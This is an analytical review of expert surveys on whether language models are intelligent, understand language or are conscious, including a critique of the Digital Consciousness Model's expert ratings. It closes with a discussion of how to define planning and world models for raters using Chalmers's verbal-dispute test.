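When researchers had to agree or disagree that current systems are intelligent, 29% agreed and 71% disagreed, so two chosen at random would give the same answer about 59% of the time. About 40% expected future systems based on similar technology to be intelligent. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents to a survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The 40% and 76% figures are forecasts, not judgments of the models that existed at the time.

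Respondents also picked from a list of animals and machines the ones they considered intelligent. Almost all chose humans. The share who chose chatbots based on language models fell between the shares for ants and amoebas, and the share for autonomous agents built on the same models was slightly lower. A reliability coefficient for this list would mainly reflect agreement on easy cases, such as humans and amoebas.

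### Whether models know or understand anything

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked the narrower question of whether language models have knowledge "empirically, in practice, now". GPT-4 was a leading model at the time. About half of the 105 respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
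|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11% | 34% |
| No | 54% | 31% |
| Any other answer | 35% | 35% |

By our calculation, the chance that two computer scientists gave the same answer is 0.34² + 0.31² + 0.35², or about a third, the lowest possible figure for three answers. This is an upper limit, because the last row combines four options: that the question is too unclear, that there is no fact of the matter, that the respondent is undecided, and "other". If equal numbers chose each of these, the chance would be 24%.

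Philosophers agreed with each other somewhat more often, up to 43% of the time on the same three-way count. The chance that a computer scientist and a philosopher gave the same answer was about a third (0.34 × 0.11 + 0.31 × 0.54 + 0.35 × 0.35), so a computer scientist was about as likely to agree with a philosopher as with another computer scientist. These numbers are rough because there were only about 38 computer scientists, and the gap between their "yes" and "no" answers was roughly one person.

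Fierro and colleagues suggest that philosophers and computer scientists reach different verdicts because they define knowledge differently. In the survey, 52% of the computer scientists agreed with a definition of knowledge as simply true belief, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. To show why the definition matters, they questioned a small model, Llama 3, about platypuses. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. The model does not know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires a consistent set of true beliefs, but it does if knowledge requires a true belief with a justification, because it gave a correct explanation when asked to go step by step.

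Different definitions probably do not fully explain why the philosophers and computer scientists disagreed about whether models know anything, since majorities of both groups accepted a definition on which knowledge comes from honestly aiming at the truth. Most of the computer scientists also reported a better understanding of language models than the philosophers did, so the groups may have had different evidence in mind. Separating these explanations would require comparing the verdicts of people who accept the same definition and know the models equally well.

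Both groups were more willing to say that models could have knowledge in theory than that current models have it. Among computer scientists, 55% said models could and 21% said they could not. Among philosophers, 24% said they could and 33% said they could not. Answers about what is possible in theory therefore cannot replace answers about current models.

In the best-known earlier survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked natural language processing (NLP) researchers whether a language model could understand language in principle, not whether any existing model did. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, when GPT-3 and PaLM were prominent. Of 327 active researchers, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power. For models also trained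 on material such as images, 67% agreed. The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought their field should. Many said this made the questions harder, but only 3 to 5% dismissed any of them as ill-posed.

Højer and colleagues compare this even split with their own finding that 36% of respondents ticked language understanding as something models lack, and they take the difference as a sign that opinion had changed since 2022. The evidence for a change is weak, because respondents to the earlier survey judged what some model could do in principle, while those in the later one judged current products. The later group also included people from many other fields, and the 64% who left the box empty were not necessarily saying that models understand language.

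Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict their peers' answers. Respondents predicted 49% agreement on average for the question about text-only models, which was close to the actual result. They also predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. An official who asks one researcher what the field thinks may therefore get an inaccurate answer, even if that researcher reports their own views accurately.

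### Differences by field, career stage and research goal

The intelligence survey is the most useful source on group differences because it covered many fields. Computational linguists were the most sceptical, with about 86% denying that current systems are intelligent, as did about 73% of those who gave their field as "AI". About 45% of cognitive scientists and computational social scientists agreed that current systems are intelligent. Specialists in human-computer interaction were the only group in which a majority agreed, but the survey included only eight of them.

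Senior researchers were more sceptical than junior ones. About 77% of them denied that the systems are intelligent, whereas about 48% of postdocs and 56% of students thought that they are. The overall figure of 29% therefore depends on how many senior researchers took part, and would probably have been higher with more students in the sample.

Respondents' answers also varied with their research goals. The 16.2% who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent, while the 21.8% whose goal was to document or criticise technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly that these systems are intelligent. A single survey cannot show whether researchers come to see intelligence in what they are trying to build or whether those who already see it are drawn to that goal.

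Højer and colleagues measured these associations with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.27 for field, 0.16 for career stage, 0.21 for wanting to create intelligent technology and 0.25 for studying its effects on society. These values are low, so knowing someone's group helps only a little in predicting their answer. The career-stage result is the least certain. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the groups did not really differ, was 0.033, and with so many comparisons, a few values that low would turn up by chance.

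The same groups differed much less over what intelligence requires. Field made no significant difference to which criteria people chose. Career stage affected only two of the ten criteria. Postdocs were less likely to choose embodiment, and students were less likely to choose interaction with an environment. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about the models than about the meaning of "intelligence". The evidence for this is limited, because some groups were very small and two people who both tick "reasoning" may mean different things by it.

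In 2022, Michael and colleagues found that men were more likely than women to agree that a text-only model could understand language (58% versus 37%), and that researchers in the United States were about twice as likely to agree as those in Europe (61% versus 31%). A panel from a single country could therefore show more agreement on this question than exists across the field.

### Subjective experience

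Researchers agree more about whether current systems are conscious, at least while most think they are not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 3.39% accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious and 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. We calculate that two respondents chosen at random would have given the same kind of answer about 70% of the time.

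That survey predates ChatGPT, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* compares it with more recent results and finds the same doubt about present systems and uncertainty about future ones.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers conducted in May 2024, when GPT-4 and its rivals were the leading models. Respondents estimated the probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates.

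| Date | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 12% | 22 points |
| 2034 | 25% | 34% | 32 points |
| 2100 | 70% | 61% | 34 points |

The median answer for 2024 was 1%, but a large minority gave much higher figures. The mean was 12%, so the upper half of the answers must have averaged about 24%. Respondents hardly agreed at all about the later dates. Their answers for 2034 and 2100 were more spread out than if each person had picked a number between 0 and 100 at random, which would have given a standard deviation of about 29 points.

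The form of the question also affected the answers. Respondents who were asked to name the year by which the probability would reach 90% gave a median of 2100, but those who were asked for the probability by 2100 gave a median of only 70%. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people who had to name a year could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early.

It is also unclear how much these answers reflect expertise. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two forms of the question, the forecasts of 825 US adults did not differ significantly from the researchers'. Many AI researchers may have thought little about consciousness, and Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers given without much prior thought may be unstable.

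For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and the study of digital minds in February and March 2025. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median probability that such systems would exist was 4.5% by 2025, 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The 2100 figure is close to that of the AI researchers, but the two groups were judging slightly different things. Caviola and Saad included simulations of brains, which should raise the probability, and excluded systems with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human, which should lower it.

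*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a later survey, conducted in 2025, of 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI. About half strongly rejected the idea that AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. Someone who believes that models think but do not feel, or who rejects the idea only for current models, could not answer such a question clearly. The survey asked about creativity separately, and only 32% strongly held that models are incapable of it. Respondents may therefore be less dismissive of some cognitive capacities than of consciousness, but showing this would require a separate question about thought.

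### Who answered, and about which models

Few researchers answer such surveys. Dreksler and colleagues emailed a random selection of authors from leading AI conferences and a journal, and 6.2% of those who received the email took part. They offered the equivalent of $50 and did not mention that the survey was about subjective experience, so people could not join because the subject interested them. However, the views of the other 94% are unknown.

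Højer and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and social media, and they acknowledge that people interested in intelligence may have been more likely to respond. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped after the background questions. If people who thought the concept of intelligence was confused were the most likely to quit, the published answers understate how much researchers disagree about it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) describes a similar bias in a survey of 155 researchers about collecting data from online workers, where researchers who already saw the workers' use of language models as a problem were more likely to take part.

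Caviola and Saad recruited from research groups and professional networks concerned with digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably has too many people who find such minds plausible or important. This can skew the average answer. Recruiting through one network can also make agreement look higher than it is in the wider field, because the network's members read the same papers and talk to each other.

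The 2022 survey shows how much the make-up of a sample can matter. Americans were 58% of its respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main professional association. On the question about text-only models, 51% of all respondents and 61% of Americans agreed, which implies that about 37% of everyone else did. If Americans had made up 35% of the sample, the overall figure would have been (0.35 × 61) + (0.65 × 37), or about 45%, a minority instead of a narrow majority. This is our calculation, and it assumes that the association's members resemble active researchers. It also corrects only for country, and respondents were probably unusual in other ways, since 37% of them had heard about the survey on Twitter.

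The surveys also took place at different stages in the development of language models, so their results reflect opinions about different kinds of systems.

| Survey | When people answered | Models they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers | 2020 | Systems before ChatGPT |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | GPT-3 and PaLM, before ChatGPT |
| Fierro and colleagues | By 2024 | GPT-4 and its contemporaries |
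| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | GPT-4 and its contemporaries |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025 | ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, such as o1 |
| Caviola and Saad | February–March 2025 | Early reasoning models |
| Loakman and Lin | 2025 | Models available during 2025 |

The dates matter most for reasoning, which 59% of respondents said models lacked around the end of 2024. Models trained specifically to reason were still new then, and many respondents may have been thinking of older ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Researchers who judge by results would probably answer differently now, but those who think a model can reach right answers without really reasoning might not. The essay's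 title shows that this doubt remains.

To find out whether opinion has changed, an organiser would have to ask a comparable group of researchers the same question again. It would help to ask about a named version of a model as well, because "current systems" refers to different models each year. If the second group rated both the old version and its successor, the organiser could tell whether researchers had changed their standards or were responding to a better model.

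## Item-by-item ratings in the Digital Consciousness Model

In the Digital Consciousness Model, which Shiller and colleagues built, a few experts answer a long list of narrow questions about one kind of system, whereas surveys of researchers ask many people a few broad questions about "current systems". A statistical model then turns the experts' answers into a probability that the system is conscious. Many of the questions are about cognition, such as whether the system can plan, judge its own chances of success or keep track of what it doesn't know.

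### From narrow questions to one probability

The specific properties that experts rate are the model's indicators. Shiller and colleagues give their number as 206, although the appendix with the survey questions contains only about 140. Here are some of them, in shortened form:

| Indicator | What experts had to judge |
|---|---|
| Planning Competence | Can the system solve problems that need complex plans with several steps? |
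| Plan Consideration Detection | Could a look inside the system show it weighing alternatives? |
| Self-competence Assessment | Can it judge how likely it is to succeed at a task before trying? |
| Uncertainty Monitoring | Does it track how unsure it is, act on that, and revise it when new evidence arrives? |
| Consistent Preferences | Does it systematically prefer or avoid certain activities in different contexts? |
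| Nociceptors | Does it have dedicated sensors or pathways for detecting damage to itself? |

Experts gave each indicator a credence, meaning how probable they thought it was that the system had that property. The authors entered obvious answers themselves, such as whether a system consists of carbon compounds. They then averaged the experts' credences and used the averages to randomly generate hundreds of complete lists of yes and no answers. An indicator with an average of 0.8 gets a yes in about 80% of the lists. An indicator that no expert answered has no effect on the result.

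Each list changes the probability that the system has each of 20 broader features, including agency, self-modelling and intelligence. The model connects the indicators to these features through 70 subfeatures, which stop a large group of similar questions from outweighing a small group just because it is larger. For example, twenty tests of grammar should not outweigh two tests of meaning.

The features in turn change the probability of consciousness by an amount that depends on the stance. The model has 13 stances. Some are scientific theories, such as Global Workspace Theory, which ties consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to the rest of the system. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is more likely to be conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person. Finally, the model averages the 13 results, giving more weight to the stances that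 a separate group of experts found more plausible.

At each level the model applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if false. The Attention Schema stance, for example, holds that consciousness comes from an internal model of one's own attention, so the authors rated self-modelling as strong evidence on this stance and as rare in systems that are not conscious. By our calculation from their formulas, these ratings imply a 75% chance that a conscious system models itself and an 11.1% chance that a non-conscious one does.

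Learning that a system models itself would then multiply the odds of consciousness by 0.75 / 0.111, or 6.75. Learning that it does not would multiply them by 0.25 / 0.889, or 0.28. If the starting probability is one in six (odds of 1 to 5), the first finding raises it to 57% and the second lowers it to 5%. So on this stance, a disagreement between raters about self-modelling can greatly change the result.

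### The raters and the results

Shiller and colleagues applied the Digital Consciousness Model to 2024 language models, chickens, humans and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that played a psychotherapist by following fixed scripts. The probabilities below are medians, and all start from a prior of one in six.

| Target | Who rated it | Lowest and highest stance | All stances, weighted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
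| 2024 language models | 16 experts, of whom 6 answered everything | 0.02 to 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Chickens | 2 experts | 0.20 to 0.82 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| Humans | The authors | 0.60 to 0.96 | 0.85 | 28.33 |
| ELIZA | The authors | No higher than 0.03 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models, but much less strongly than it did for ELIZA. One figure in the table looks wrong, because lowering the probability from one in six to 0.006 requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.03, and the published ratio of 0.05 would lower it only to 0.01. The error does not change the order of the four targets.

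For the language models, the probability of consciousness rose on four stances and fell on nine. It was highest on Cognitive Complexity, the stance based on rich and interconnected processing, and lowest on Biological Analogy and Field Mechanisms. This split partly reflects the difference between judging what a system does and judging how it is built. The plausibility weights had little effect. Weighting the stances equally left the language models at 0.08 and lowered chickens from 0.49 to 0.47.

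The starting probability matters far more. Shiller and colleagues chose one in six partly because it spreads the results out enough to show differences, and they do not endorse the 8% as an estimate. Applying the likelihood ratio of 0.43 to other starting points gives a rough idea of how far the answer moves (our calculation):

| Starting probability | Result for 2024 language models |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
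| 17% | 8% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 90% | 79% |

These figures are approximate because the final averaging over stances does not follow Bayes' rule. For humans with a starting probability of 50%, the same approximation gives 97%, while the model gave 95%.

The authors are more confident in the direction of the evidence and the ranking of the systems, which stayed the same when they reran the model with starting probabilities from 10% to 90%. The direction changed under only one stance, which ties consciousness to feedback loops of any kind. Under that stance, the evidence favoured consciousness in language models when the starting probability was a loosely held 50%, but counted against it when the 50% was firmly held.

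The results also depend on how strongly each feature counts for each stance. The authors set these strengths after reading the literature and consulting specialists. When they used five grades of strength instead of nine, the results moved in the same directions but often less far. On the Global Workspace stance, the probability for humans fell from about 0.80 to about 0.4.

The ranking could depend on who the raters were, which none of these tests varied. The targets had different panels, and the paper does not report whether any expert rated more than one target. If the two chicken experts tended to give high credences, chickens would score higher relative to language models for that reason alone. Generous raters are unlikely to explain the gap between humans and ELIZA. The comparison between chickens and language models is less secure because it rests on two experts for chickens and, on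 some questions, as few as six for language models.

Shiller and colleagues also show how much the result for each target varied between random draws. This variation does not measure agreement between experts. It was smallest for humans, which the authors attribute partly to the smaller number of experts. It was large for chickens, which they attribute partly to "uncertainty or disagreement among experts", and the model does not distinguish uncertainty from disagreement.

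### What the average hides

Suppose six experts each give one indicator a credence of 0.5, while on another indicator three give 0 and three give 1. Both average 0.5, so the model treats the two indicators identically, marking each as present in half the draws. But the experts are unsure about the first indicator and split into two confident camps on the second. Unless the camps understood the question differently, one of them is completely wrong. Further tests of the system might help the experts decide about the first indicator. For the second, the organiser needs to find out what the camps disagree about, because each may already think the evidence is clear.

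More information disappears when experts split the same way on many items. In another invented example, each of five indicators doubles the odds of consciousness if present and halves them if absent. Three experts are certain that a system has all five, and three others are certain that it has none. The starting probability is again one in six.

| How the answers are combined | Probability of consciousness |
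|---|---|
| Only the experts who say yes to everything | 86% |
| Only the experts who say no to everything | 0.6% |
| One run for each expert, then an average of the six results | 44% |
| An average of the six experts' credences, then random draws | 24% |

The last row follows the published method. Every indicator has an average of 0.5 and the computer draws each one separately, so most lists contain two or three of the five indicators. Only one list in 16 matches the answers of any of the six experts. The result, 24%, is far from the conclusions of both camps and from their average. With a high starting probability, the difference would be in the opposite direction, so the method does not consistently favour low or high results.

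Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that separate draws make related indicators vary more independently than they really do. The model can also run on one expert's answers at a time, and they suggest using this in future work to compare the six complete surveys. The comparison would show whether the 8% is a typical expert's result or a midpoint between very different ones.

Some averages are less reliable than others because ten of the 16 experts answered only some of the questions. If individual credences had a standard deviation of 30 points, an average from six experts would have a standard error of about 12 points, and an average from all 16 would have one of about 7.5. Two indicators may also have different averages only because different experts rated them.

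The paper does not report how closely the experts agreed on any indicator, whether as a standard deviation, a distribution of answers or a coefficient. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an average near 0.5 means that individual experts were unsure or that they disagreed with each other. The six complete surveys would be enough to calculate an intraclass correlation across the indicators, but not across language models, because the experts rated the models only as a group.

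Easy items could inflate the coefficient, as Field Mechanisms did in the plausibility ratings. Nearly everyone would presumably agree that language models can follow instructions to use a tool and that they have no sensors for bodily damage. An analyst should therefore calculate the coefficient separately for the cognitive indicators.

### When the answer depends on the rater's theory

Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind the Digital Consciousness Model, had hoped to avoid disputes over the indicators. An early post about the model described them as properties that researchers could test or verify objectively. One example was counting the tokens, or word fragments, in a text. A language model could do this reliably only by checking how many times it had been applied, so success would be evidence of a form of introspection.

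Some questions in the final survey come close to this ideal, such as whether developers trained the system with explicit reward signals, which is a matter of record. Others are harder to settle, such as an item on emotional understanding that requires more than "simple pattern matching". Experts who see the same impressive conversation may disagree about whether it goes beyond that.

Shiller and colleagues use Consistent Preferences as their main example of a theory-laden item. Suppose a language model regularly chooses to write poems over filling in spreadsheets. One expert may count any stable pattern of choice as a preference and answer 0.9. Another may accept the same record of choices but answer 0.1, because they think a preference requires caring about the outcome. Experts may also disagree about what counts as the same model. The model's choices might change with its standing instructions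 or its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. An expert who treats each configuration as a separate system could find consistent preferences, while one who treats them all as the same system could find the preferences inconsistent.

*Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness*, a blog post about the model, similarly reports that specialists disagree widely about whether language models can have preferences at all. It warns that anyone who understands such concepts differently from the raters will probably get different results.

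Theory-laden items can also make the model circular. An expert who doubts that machines can be conscious may for that reason deny that they have preferences. Preferences count as evidence of consciousness under the Simple Valence stance, which links consciousness to treating things as good or bad. The expert's doubt then lowers the probability of consciousness as though it were an observation about the system. An expert who already believes that language models are conscious could raise the probability in the same way.

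Shiller and colleagues propose checking how closely experts' answers follow their prior opinions about machine consciousness. An organiser could ask for those opinions before the survey and compare how strongly they correlate with the answers to each item. The correlation should be weak for the question about reward training, and a strong correlation for Consistent Preferences would suggest that ratings of that item partly reflect the rater's prior opinion. Shiller and colleagues also recommend a more diverse panel, including people with no settled view. This would make the average less dependent on one school of thought, but it would probably increase disagreement on theory-laden items and would not show which theory was right.

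Their most ambitious proposal is to treat ratings as evidence about whether an indicator is present, not as facts. The model would then compare how likely the experts' answers are if the indicator is present with how likely they are if it is absent. For example, suppose each expert says yes 70% of the time when the indicator is present and 40% of the time when it is absent. If six experts independently say yes, the likelihood ratio is (0.7 / 0.4)⁶, or about 29, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 97%. On a theory-laden item, the answers might depend mostly on the expert, with 55% saying yes when the indicator is present and 45% when it is absent. Six yeses would then give a ratio of only 3.3 and raise the same starting probability to 77%. Under the published method, if six experts are certain of a yes, the indicator is present in every draw.

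The authors did not adopt this approach because they had no principled way to choose such percentages, and with so few experts the choice would have largely determined the results. In the two examples, the same six answers lead to 97% or 77% depending on how accurate the experts are assumed to be. Nobody can directly measure experts' accuracy about preferences without an answer key. Researchers might be able to measure it for indicators they can test, such as whether a model predicts its own success, but accuracy on those items might not carry over to the others.

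A credence can also be hard to interpret because many indicators come in degrees, but the model treats each one as present or absent. A credence of 0.5 for planning might mean that the expert has no idea whether the system can plan, or that the expert is sure it plans moderately well. *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* argues that this is not a serious problem because people are usually less certain about a trait when a system has less of it. That may often be true, but someone who has studied a model's planning closely could be very certain that it is mediocre. One survey question asks how well the system navigates mazes and video games, which experts cannot answer with a probability. Separate scales for the degree of a property and the rater's confidence would remove this ambiguity.

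The survey also contains two items with almost the same name, Self-Representation and Self-Representations. Both concern whether the system represents itself differently from other things, but the first refers to behavioural evidence across contexts and the second to structurally or functionally distinct representations. If the two answers differ greatly in the six complete surveys, the wording probably matters a lot. If they are nearly identical, the model may be counting one judgment twice, a risk that Shiller and colleagues acknowledge for correlated indicators in general.

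### Which language models the experts had in mind

The survey covered "2024 LLMs" (large language models). Shiller and colleagues define these as the leading models of 2024, excluding more recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They give GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples, but their definition excludes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025 as a reasoning model.

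This could easily affect the cognitive ratings. An expert thinking of GPT-4 might give a low credence that language models can solve problems that need long plans, while one thinking of Gemini 2.5 Pro might give a high one. The two could agree about both models and still appear to disagree in the data. Another expert might answer 0.5 because only some models in the group have the property, so the same number could mean different things.

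The survey also includes questions about using tools, recalling past events and maintaining relationships with particular people. Experts' answers may depend on whether they are thinking of a product with web search or stored memory. Naming a single version, with its settings, instructions and tools, would avoid most of these problems.

Shiller and colleagues say they chose 2024 models partly because specialists understood them well enough for "reliable expert judgments". Asking sixteen experts to rate several named models would have tested this claim well. Ratings of even two models, GPT-4 and a reasoning model, would have shown whether the experts agreed on which was better at planning or at judging its own limits.

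### The 2026 update and the individual answers

On 20 August 2026, *The Economist* published "The search for consciousness inside LLMs", which used the same model and indicators. According to a note on the title page of the paper by Shiller and colleagues, the article drew on updated data and a calibration process from a forthcoming version of the model. The note gives no details of the new ratings or the calibration.

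Calibration usually means adjusting a method until its results match known cases. For consciousness, the only known cases are those that nearly everyone accepts. The authors informally checked that the first version of the Digital Consciousness Model gave sensible results for humans, chickens and ELIZA. Formally adjusting it to fit such cases might make the overall probabilities more believable. But this would not show whether experts agree about a language model's planning or self-knowledge, because very different sets of ratings could produce the same probability for humans.

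Any difference between the 2026 results and the original 8% could come from newer language models, different raters or the calibration. Running the original ratings through the new version would isolate the effect of calibration. Separating the effect of newer models from that of different raters would require some of the same experts to rate both the old models and the new ones.

The paper includes the experts' plausibility ratings but not their answers on the indicators, so readers cannot tell from the paper which indicators the experts disagreed about most. Those individual answers would be more useful for judging agreement than another overall probability. The paper describes its public code repository as containing the main model code and a script for sensitivity tests, and does not mention expert answers.

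A table with one row for each indicator would fill most of this gap. It could give the number of experts who answered, their average credence, the standard deviation, and the shares who answered below 0.2 and above 0.8. When the average is near 0.5, those shares would help distinguish a panel split between high and low answers from one that was unsure. The authors could publish the table without identifying anyone, and the next group to rate language models could use it to decide which questions to rewrite.

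## Defining planning, world models, self-knowledge and agency for raters

When a panel splits over a question, the organiser needs to know whether the raters disagree about the model or about the meaning of a word. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to find out in *Verbal Disputes*. He starts with William James's example of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who argue about whether he goes round the squirrel agree on where the man and the squirrel went and differ only over the phrase.

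### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is about a word by banning the word. The two sides then look for a sentence they still disagree about that was part of the original argument. If they find one, they disagree at least partly about facts, and if they can't, the dispute was probably about the word.

When people dispute what something is, Chalmers replaces the term with numbered versions, one for each side's definition. In an invented example, two raters score a model from 0 to 100.

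| Question | Rater A | Rater B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well does the model plan? | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Planning-1: how well does it find steps that reach a goal? | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Planning-2: how far does it settle on later words before writing towards them? | 25 | 20 | 5 |

Rater A had the first definition in mind and rater B had the second. Once both have scored both versions, the gap between them falls from 60 points to 5, so almost all of it came from their different definitions. If it had fallen only to 30, they would have been disagreeing partly about the model. The same procedure can reveal false agreement, in which two raters give the same score but are using different definitions.

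A dispute can be verbal between one pair of raters and substantive between another, so the result for one pair may not hold for the rest of the panel. Twelve raters make 66 pairs, so having everyone score every definition is easier than interviewing each pair.

Chalmers offers the test as a guide, not a mechanical procedure. It fails when people have no other words for what they disagree about. For example, in a language whose only moral term was "good", banning that term would hide real moral disagreements. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some merely verbal disputes. If raters still disagree once the term is banned, that is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that they disagree about facts.

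### Planning

Researchers in automated planning define a plan as a list of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A plan is valid only if each action is possible at the point where it occurs, and a computer can check this.

Language models used to do badly by this standard, and a series of studies concluded that they could not plan. Newer models do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and moving goods by truck, and checked every answer with a validation program. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program. It still solved 231 after the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, so its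 success did not depend mainly on familiar words.

A rater could reasonably expect a planner to do more than produce valid plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also examined whether systems can act step by step and notice when no plan exists. It used 50 tasks described in ordinary English, ten of them impossible. The best combination of model and method solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it could submit a complete plan. When systems had to act through tools, and a single impossible action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. Systems recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10% of attempts. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was small and already old, so stronger models might do much better.

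Other researchers look for planning inside the network. In 2025, a team at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The team looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that stand for concepts, and found that those for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 other poems, the team injected a feature for a chosen word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. However, the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

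*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) builds a two-part definition of planning on this experiment. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words before it so that they lead up to it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this is not backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it is about to write "accountant" meets both conditions. Of the five Qwen-3 models analysed in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), did this consistently.

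In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use almost the same two-part definition as Hanna and Ameisen but reach a very different conclusion. They tested 23 open models and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present even in models with one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even their larger models seldom plan far ahead when writing couplets.

Both groups altered the rhyme information at the end of the first line, and both found that the last word of the second line often changed to match. They disagree about whether the earlier words in the second line lead up to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues took finished second lines, removed the last word, and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. Hanna and Ameisen compared lines written with and without the altered rhyme,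 and found that the altered lines made the new rhyme no more likely. They add that the results for the larger models leaned toward planning, so part of the disagreement is about how strong the effect has to be to count as planning.

The last word can also change without any planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that, in larger models, a probe can read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. But according to a summary of the paper, only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B, used the information stored there. The others kept referring back to the rhyming word in the first line. Altering that word's representation would change the ending whether a model planned the line or improvised it.

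*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) avoided this problem by replacing everything that small open models had stored at the line break with what they had stored there for a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Anthropic result, because the models were at least a hundred times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

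The answer can also vary between tasks for a single model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet and found that it improvised its rhyme. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised.

If raters may not use the word "plan", part of their disagreement goes away. They may agree that a model solves most transport problems and that its rhymes depend on the first line. They may still disagree about whether the middle of a line prepares for its last word, which is a factual question. Two rating questions would separate these issues:

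- Given 100 new transport problems in plain English, each needing 20 to 30 steps, how many will this version of the model solve without tools, according to a checking program?
- If researchers change the rhyme information at the line break and nowhere else, in how many of 100 couplets will the middle of the line change so that it leads up to the new rhyme?

Experts can still disagree about both numbers, but an experiment could later show who was closer.

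### World models

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They note that other researchers apply the term to video generators whose output appears to obey the laws of physics, whether or not anything inside them tracks objects. Under a third, stricter use, a world model is a sign of humanlike understanding. If asked whether the same system has a world model, a computer-vision specialist, an interpretability researcher and a philosopher could therefore each answer a different question.

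The Othello experiment, in which researchers recovered the board position from inside a network trained only on lists of moves, is the best-known evidence. Some experts take it to mean that the network simulates the game. Gupta and Pruthi cite similar results for chess, but they also cite research suggesting that such networks learn a collection of heuristics instead of a clean model. Each heuristic would work in certain situations, and together they would usually give the right board position.

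These two readings imply different results in unusual situations. A network that applies the real rules should handle positions that rarely come up in play, while one that relies on rules of thumb learned from common positions should often fail on them. The network trained on Manhattan taxi rides failed in this way when researchers introduced detours. Raters who disagree about "world models" can drop the term and predict how often a network will go wrong on rare cases. If their predictions match, they probably disagree about what the term means.

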